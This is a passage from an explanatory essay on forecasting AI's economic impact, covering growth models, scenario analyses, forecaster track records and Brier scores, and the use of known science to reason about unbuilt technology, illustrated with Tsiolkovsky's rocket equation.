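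When people do the research, the number of researchers limits how far it can expand. If the research workforce grows 1% a year, ideas can grow by only a third of 1% a year in the long run. Machines could remove that limit because an economy can build more of them. More ideas would raise output, some of that output would pay for more machines to do research, and those machines would find more ideas.

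This loop doesn't have to speed up. Suppose society spends a fixed share of output on research, and 1% more ideas eventually raises output by b%. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to Q<sup>b</sup> / Q<sup>3</sup>, where Q is the stock of ideas. If b is greater than 3, research funding grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite. If b is less than 3, the difficulty grows faster than the funding, so growth slows.

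Jones and Tonetti call the ratio of the two forces Φ, which is b/3 with these numbers. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. They estimate Φ at 0.95 if automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, and at 2.06 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

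With 1% population growth, a Φ of 0.95 implies that income per person will eventually grow by 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 implies 9%, and anything above 1 implies an explosion. No economist can measure these inputs to within 5%, so the formula is a poor guide to which outcome to expect, though it is useful for showing what the outcome depends on.

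### Weak links

Even a powerful loop can be slow if people still have to do some of the essential work. A hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses still needs someone to lift patients and calm them. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model, how much weak links matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

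Suppose AI does a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The table shows the gain for software and for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all paid labour.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
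| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, infinitely good AI in every office job would raise GDP by less than a fifth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to the value assumed for σ, and the table shows why. σ is poorly known. Jones's later model with Korinek uses 0.5, and published estimates range from below 1 to above it. If σ is 1 or more, the gain in the formula has no limit.

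In the long run, the outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, infinitely productive machines for the other 95% raise output about 3.6 times when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. With automation at its historical pace, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we can't use current growth data to tell which one we are on.

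At that historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti marked these March figures as preliminary. By July, their fast case reached 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider.

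Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence also depends on uncertain estimates. To measure how fast automation spread, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their main historical finding, based on these estimates, is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation really spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the same equations give a figure of only 0.1 points.

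Weak links limit AI's effect on growth more than they limit the harm it can do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at programming might add little to GDP and still help a criminal attack the financial system.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the low and high estimates into one model. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published it in September. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic profits when people expect a lot from AI, and some of the model's inputs come from data on how people use Claude. But the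 paper lists its equations and parameters, and an online version lets anyone change the main ones, so readers can check how much the results depend on Anthropic's choices.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62% of the total, have jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices. AI directly affects only their tasks. It affects everyone else, such as builders and drivers, indirectly.

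In the middle scenario, called "substantial," AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, including, for example, contract review. Lawyers use AI on 40% of contracts, which cuts the cost of those reviews by about a third. AI does three quarters of these reviews alone and helps a lawyer with the rest. For every four tasks that AI takes over, one new task appears for people.

The productivity gain follows the same logic as Acemoglu's:

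TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The calculation multiplies labour's share of income (0.6) by the share of tasks AI can affect (m), how often people use it on those tasks (d) and the gain each time, in logarithms (a). The substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The modest scenario gives 0.7%, almost exactly Acemoglu's result, and the extreme one gives 14%. The extreme result is about twenty times the modest one because m is 2.5 times as large, d is three times as large and a is 2.7 times as large.

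Modeling the effects on jobs and wages takes several more steps. When AI takes over a task, all the wages once paid for it go to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers. Firms then want fewer cognitive workers. They could keep everyone if pay immediately fell far enough, but Korinek and colleagues assume that pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, so firms lay people off. Those people look for work in other fields, where they are much less likely to be hired than people already working there. Unemployment rises when layoffs outpace hiring.

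| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI (m × d) | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Result in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
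| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the country is a third richer, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Builders and drivers gain about as much as office workers lose, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would offset office workers' losses. They add that no government has ever made transfers this large in response to a new technology.

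### What the equations cannot supply

The results for workers depend heavily on two numbers that are the same in all three scenarios. One is how readily the economy adds capital, such as data centres, when returns rise. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.7% higher than without AI, but 9.2% lower if capital responds a third as strongly. The other is how quickly pay adjusts. If wages for cognitive work fell at once, they would drop by 42% and total unemployment would be 3.1%, lower than without AI. If they fell very slowly, unemployment would reach 15.2%. Korinek and colleagues say that economists have no agreed value for this speed, so the 11.9% in the table depends partly on the value they chose.

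The model also has no loop in which AI improves AI, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues include the results of any self-improvement in the assumed gain per task. The research they do model adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030, an effect they call "likely a lower bound".

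Korinek and colleagues also left out falling demand and financial crises. In the CitriniResearch memo, people who lose their jobs stop spending and the economy collapses in 2028. GDP booms in the extreme scenario despite unemployment above the memo's 10.2%, but this isn't evidence against the memo because the model omits those risks. Someone who thinks the memo breaks the rules of economics would need a model in which such a crash could happen but doesn't.

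Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios and say that nobody can rule any of them out today. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's economists, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they are "not predetermined". To turn the scenarios into a forecast, someone has to choose probabilities, and the model can't be used to determine which are right. A planner who gives the modest scenario 60%, the substantial one 30% and the extreme one 10% should expect GDP to be 6.7% higher in 2030 than without AI, and nearly half of that comes from the scenario she considers least likely. Moving ten percentage points from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the figure to 9.8%.

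Surveying the public doesn't settle the odds of each scenario either. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher. But only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needed, and the remaining inputs came from the substantial scenario, which probably pulled the results towards it. The answers also varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

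The equations still help rule out inconsistent scenarios, such as one in which AI does a third of all work very cheaply but output barely changes, with no bottleneck specified. They also show which assumptions matter enough to be worth measuring.

### Three assumptions behind the gap

AI Frontiers traces the gap between 0.1% and 30% to three questions: which tasks AI can automate, how fast institutions adapt, and whether AI can automate research. The formula behind the September scenarios shows how much the first two contribute. In the modest scenario, AI raises TFP by 0.7%. With the extreme scenario's technology (more tasks and larger gains) but the same slow adoption, the increase is 4.8%. With faster adoption as well, it is 14%.

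Even if firms used AI for every cognitive task in the economy and gained as much per task as in the extreme scenario, the same formula would give a total rise of about 30%. The highest forecasts are for a rise of that size every year. Growth that fast requires machines that keep improving and spread to nearly all work, which in these models means AI also does the research.

People can test each assumption before AGI arrives, though some of the proposed tests are weaker than they look. Acemoglu expects AI to struggle with tasks where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing patients or teaching a class. AI Frontiers describes Korinek as placing tasks on a scale of difficulty that AI will keep moving up. It suggests watching wages, and says Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs. But tradespeople also do very well in the extreme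 scenario, so their pay is a weak test. Pay in professions such as teaching and medicine is a better one. If it falls because AI does much of the work, Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has failed.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects barely 0.5. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to institutional friction. For example, even an AI that reads scans well can be held up by device regulators, insurers and the question of who pays when it misses a tumour. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether AI use is growing quickly in medicine and other heavily regulated fields, where friction should be strongest.

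The sign to look for in research is output that grows with spending on computers instead of with the number of scientists. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found no upturn in American patents per researcher and no faster drug approvals. Mathematics and AI research have since sped up. Williams recounts November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both fields need little or no laboratory work. Drug development will be a harder test of whether weak links hold research back, because it needs patients and time.

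### What the economic data can show so far

According to the September paper's figures, by mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, so it did 1.4% of all work. At the gains assumed in the three scenarios, that would have raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, an effect that ordinary fluctuations easily hide.

The evidence on jobs fits this. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market up to September as "relatively muted", with mixed findings on starting pay in exposed occupations. Acemoglu said in August that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service had barely changed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). He also called Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford "the main scholar showing the potential job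 losses from AI", so the effects may differ for particular groups of workers.

These data contradict predictions that AI would have eliminated most office jobs by now. They are not evidence for the modest scenario over the extreme one, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

Later figures will also need careful interpretation. Unemployment in 2030 is 3.9% in the modest scenario and 4.6% in the substantial one, a gap that a mild slowdown could produce without any AI. Fast GDP growth would be stronger evidence, but growth reached 4.7% in 1999, and building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI they run never raises productivity. Labour's share of income fell by a little over four points in the four decades after 1980, so a drop of half a point would not show that AI was responsible, but a drop of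 four points in four years would be hard to explain without it.

Office jobs, output and builders' pay are more informative together than any one of them is alone. Office jobs and output both fall in a recession, but in the extreme scenario output surges and builders' pay climbs while office jobs disappear.

Researchers should be able to tell the scenarios apart sooner by how much work AI does than by its effects on the economy. Under the adoption paths that Korinek and colleagues assume, AI will do about 2% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. A statistical agency could estimate that share by asking workers which tasks they did last week and how many of those they did with AI.

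## Forecasts by experts and skilled forecasters, and how they scored

Economic models can't determine how likely each scenario is, so people have to estimate it. Researchers usually ask specialists, or people who have forecast well in the past, and combine their answers into one number. How much to trust that number depends on how the researchers asked and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

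### Collecting and combining judgements

Researchers first need a question that somebody can later resolve. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. These criteria are clear but strict. If an AI solved a problem in 2026, the question could stay open for years while referees checked the proof, so people who expect a solution in 2026 might answer 2029.

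Other outcomes have no official measure. For these, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the largest forecasting studies, sometimes asks forecasters what a panel of experts will later agree on. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Forecasts of what the panel will say are easy to misread as probabilities of the event itself. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented them that way, and the institute corrected this after readers complained. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to call AI progress "rapid" in 2030 may be sure that progress will be slow and that those panelists will misjudge it.

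Researchers then have to combine the answers. If three people give an event 1%, 10% and 60%, the average is 24% and the median is 10%. The one high answer pulls the average up, but the median would still be 10% if the third person had said 11%. When a survey asks for dates, researchers also have to fit a curve to each person's answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

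Survey results can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. AI had improved a lot in that year, so researchers had reason to change their minds, but a 48-year shift in one year also shows that the estimate for full automation was imprecise.

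### The Brier score

For a forecast q, the Brier score is

(q − o)<sup>2</sup>

where o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. Here are the scores of two forecasters who disagree about an unlikely event:

| Forecast | Score if the event fails | Score if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of q scores on average

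(q − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe.

A single outcome, however, is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the true chance of an event is 25%, the forecaster who said 25% is exactly right, but three times out of four the event won't happen and she will score worse than the one who gave a lower probability. Her advantage shows only over many questions. With 20 independent questions of this kind, she scores better about 77% of the time.

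Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, because if the event never happens, most of the forecasters will be dead before anyone can score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting one another's judgements. The paper acknowledges that the gains may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to study the other side's arguments, but if they all share a mistake, the best score goes to whoever predicts that mistake.

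### Earlier long-range forecasts

Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what their expertise was worth. Tetlock then collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over two decades. On average the experts barely beat chance, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue.

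Tetlock later found superforecasters, who did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. He and his colleagues also scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts over decades on some subjects, but forecasters can't assume it will do so on theirs.

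Older predictions about AI have a discouraging record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. Predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts, partly because some people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey shows that many specialists took the idea seriously, but Armstrong and Sotala's results are a reason not to rely on the dates.

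### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by having forecasters argue with each other. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The experts included specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, although they are sometimes described simply as AI experts.

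For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5% and the median AI expert 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Participants read one another's arguments, had incentives to explain their reasoning, and earned rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

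The participants had dozens of questions to answer and may not have spent enough time on this one, so the institute organised an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months. They had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

This is good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. It is weaker evidence about how persuadable most people are, because the institute chose participants who already disagreed strongly, and people with strong views have often heard the main arguments before.

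### Weak arguments and strong priors

The Asterisk essay attributes the deadlock to arguments that are weak compared with people's priors, which come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. Economic models are one example of such arguments. Jones and Tonetti's equations produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who doubts the assumptions behind explosive growth has little reason to change her mind.

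Forecasters who accept the same evidence can still disagree widely if they start from different priors. A superforecaster who puts the probability of explosive growth at 2.5% gives it odds of 1 to 39, and an expert who puts it at 25% gives it odds of 1 to 3. If both accept evidence that doubles the odds, the superforecaster moves to 4.9% and the expert to 40%, and the gap between them grows from 22.5 to about 35 percentage points. Raising the superforecaster to 25% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by 13. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 would end the dispute by bringing the two to 96% and 99.7%.

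Priors can't be the whole explanation. If the two groups had agreed on how strong the tournament's arguments were, both medians should have moved in the same direction. Only the superforecasters' median moved, so the groups probably also judged the arguments differently. The essay notes that it is partly circular to call an argument weak because it failed to persuade. AI Frontiers gives more reason for hope, since it traces the dispute over growth to assumptions that researchers can test. The two explanations are compatible, because test results may overcome priors even if arguments are too weak to do so.

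Forecasters can say in advance which results would change their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%. Planners can use a conditional forecast like this to decide what to watch for, even while the two groups disagree about how likely such rapid progress is.

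### Who underestimated AI

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
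| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But all four outcomes depended on the pace of progress in language models, so one misjudgement could have caused all four failures.

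The error may have come partly from forecasts of spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates and finds the largest disagreement over this spending. Participants expected it to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34–91%. Epoch could draw on research that did not exist when the tournament closed.

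Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, much as in Tetlock's early research. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either.

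The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views about 2100 to trust. Because the correlation was so weak, forecasters' accuracy can't be used to settle the dispute over explosive growth.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

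| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
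| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but many respondents made their predictions after OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had already beaten earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would score by always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to show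 a lack of skill. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so one year's results can't show which group is right about the longer term.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI capabilities most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd, who writes about AGI and is a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Those forecasts were higher than most panel members', yet AI reached 94% by September 2026.

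Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal amounts over time. On a trend that doubles, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated AI progress. Many of them were for the end of 2026, and Todd scored them in October. A forecast is proved too low as soon as AI exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until its deadline passes. Still, several of the misses are too large for this to explain. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 LEAP's experts expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the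 year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In the same survey, their median date for AI that can do eight-hour tasks this reliably was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Over nine months, they also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

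### A famous problem solved 28 years early

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, in September 2026. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* recounts how the Riemann hypothesis was proved with Claude's help that November.

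The researchers had moved in the wrong direction. In the 2023 round of the survey, the answer was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A median of 2054 allows some chance of an early solution, so one early solution doesn't prove the forecast unreasonable. But other groups made forecasts much closer to the event, and they were also far too low. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2027. Todd gave 7%. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that it would happen that year, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.9025.

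In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One success doesn't make Schmidt a reliable forecaster, but it shows that rejecting a forecast for how it sounds can mean rejecting a correct one. A better objection would have been that AI had so far solved only problems with known answers. Todd had that doubt too, and a few months of results were enough to test it.

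### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd expected rapid progress in AI, but wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". Superforecasters tend to start from base rates and expect little change, so they forecast the economy well but underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve.

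These correct forecasts are weak evidence about the 2030s, because someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed that next year's economy would resemble this year's would have made the same forecasts.

Ordinary forecasts for the next few years also differ less than the public debate suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was annual US growth of 2.5%. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2% over the medium term. Asterisk, by contrast, describes economists as expecting AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, and technologists as expecting much more, possibly 30%. People who publish forecasts of 30% are probably not typical of those who work on AI.

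Faster progress in AI has not ended the dispute. In September 2026, the economists Moll and Imas accepted in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. They still called economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggested 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. Their position suggests that much of the disagreement is now about how economies respond to technology, which benchmark results can't settle.

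EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within one year by the end of 2033. The bettors will learn the answer 67 years before the tournament's participants would. The odds are about four to one against, which implies a probability of roughly 20%, though one bet reflects the views of only a few people.

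### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, whereas a year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far, though people's lead has nearly disappeared.

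AI forecasters and top human forecasters are good at ordinary questions, but Alexander notes that both have underestimated AI progress. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect unemployment. Planners need answers to those questions, but nobody can check the answers by rerunning a country's history with a different policy. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

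## Working out the effects of unbuilt technology from known science

Forecasters build their track records on technologies that exist or soon will. A researcher can study a technology nobody has built, such as a human mind running on a computer, by assuming it exists and using established science to work out what would follow. This reasoning can be as strict as in any branch of engineering, even though many of the premises are familiar from novels and films.

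Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, uses known science to show what an unbuilt technology could physically do, without predicting when it will exist. He calls this *exploratory engineering*. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him comparing it to the first phase of ordinary engineering, when designers work out a concept. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that the result is an understanding of what future factories could produce, rather than a product. Drexler claims the method can answer only some questions, described in the abstract of his lecture *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (Oxford Martin School, 2013) as "a limited yet illuminating range".

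### What the rocket equation proved in 1903

In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky asked whether any machine could carry people beyond the atmosphere. He first ruled out balloons and guns. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory fire a projectile 300 km up, but everything inside would briefly weigh about a thousand times more than normal. A rocket avoids this because it can speed up gently over several minutes.

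A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of gas Δm at speed u, conservation of momentum means that its own speed rises by u × Δm / m. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilogram of fuel adds more speed than the one before. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation:

v = u × ln(m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>)

Here v is the final speed, m<sub>0</sub> is the mass at launch, m<sub>1</sub> is the mass once the fuel is burned, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rocket therefore needs a mass ratio, m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>, of e<sup>v/u</sup>. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance.

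| Exhaust speed | Roughly typical of | Mass ratio needed | Fuel as a share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | Gunpowder | about 12,000 | 99.99% |
| 2.5 km/s | The best liquid-fuel rockets of 1945 | 43 | 98% |
| 4.4 km/s | Modern hydrogen and oxygen engines | 8.5 | 88% |
| 5.7 km/s | Tsiolkovsky's figure for hydrogen and oxygen | 5.2 | 81% |

The numbers differ so much because a rocket gains the same speed, about 0.69 × u, each time it burns away half of its remaining mass. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s it has to halve its mass about three times, and at 1 km/s between 13 and 14 times. Engineers can build a rocket that carries seven or eight times its empty mass in fuel, but not one that carries 12,000 times. Even the smaller ratio is difficult, and they usually make it easier by dropping empty stages on the way up.

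Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed that chemical fuel could take a rocket into orbit, but that gunpowder could not. The first result holds even though he overestimated the exhaust speed by assuming that all the heat from burning hydrogen would become motion. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, he found that a rocket would almost reach orbital speed with three times its own mass in fuel. At a realistic exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, it needs about five times its own mass, which engineers can still manage.

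Another part of the same paper turned out to be wrong. Tsiolkovsky had noticed that lighter elements tend to release more energy when they combine, and he expected undiscovered, still lighter elements to release incomparably more. He supported this with the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled all of space, an idea they later abandoned. The rocket equation has lasted because it depends only on conservation of momentum. Both the ether and conservation of momentum counted as known science in 1903, so readers of such work have to ask which parts of science its conclusions depend on.

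Tsiolkovsky's equation could not predict when a rocket would reach space. He wrote that solving the whole problem would take a thousand times more work than he had done. His paper had little influence outside Russia because nobody translated it until much later. The first rocket to reach space, 41 years after the paper, was a German V-2, a weapon. Nobody could have derived that military use from the equation, or the later uses in weather forecasting and satellite navigation. Tsiolkovsky also wrote science fiction to popularise his ideas among young readers, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin*, but anyone could check every step of the derivation without reading his stories.

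### Clarke's satellites

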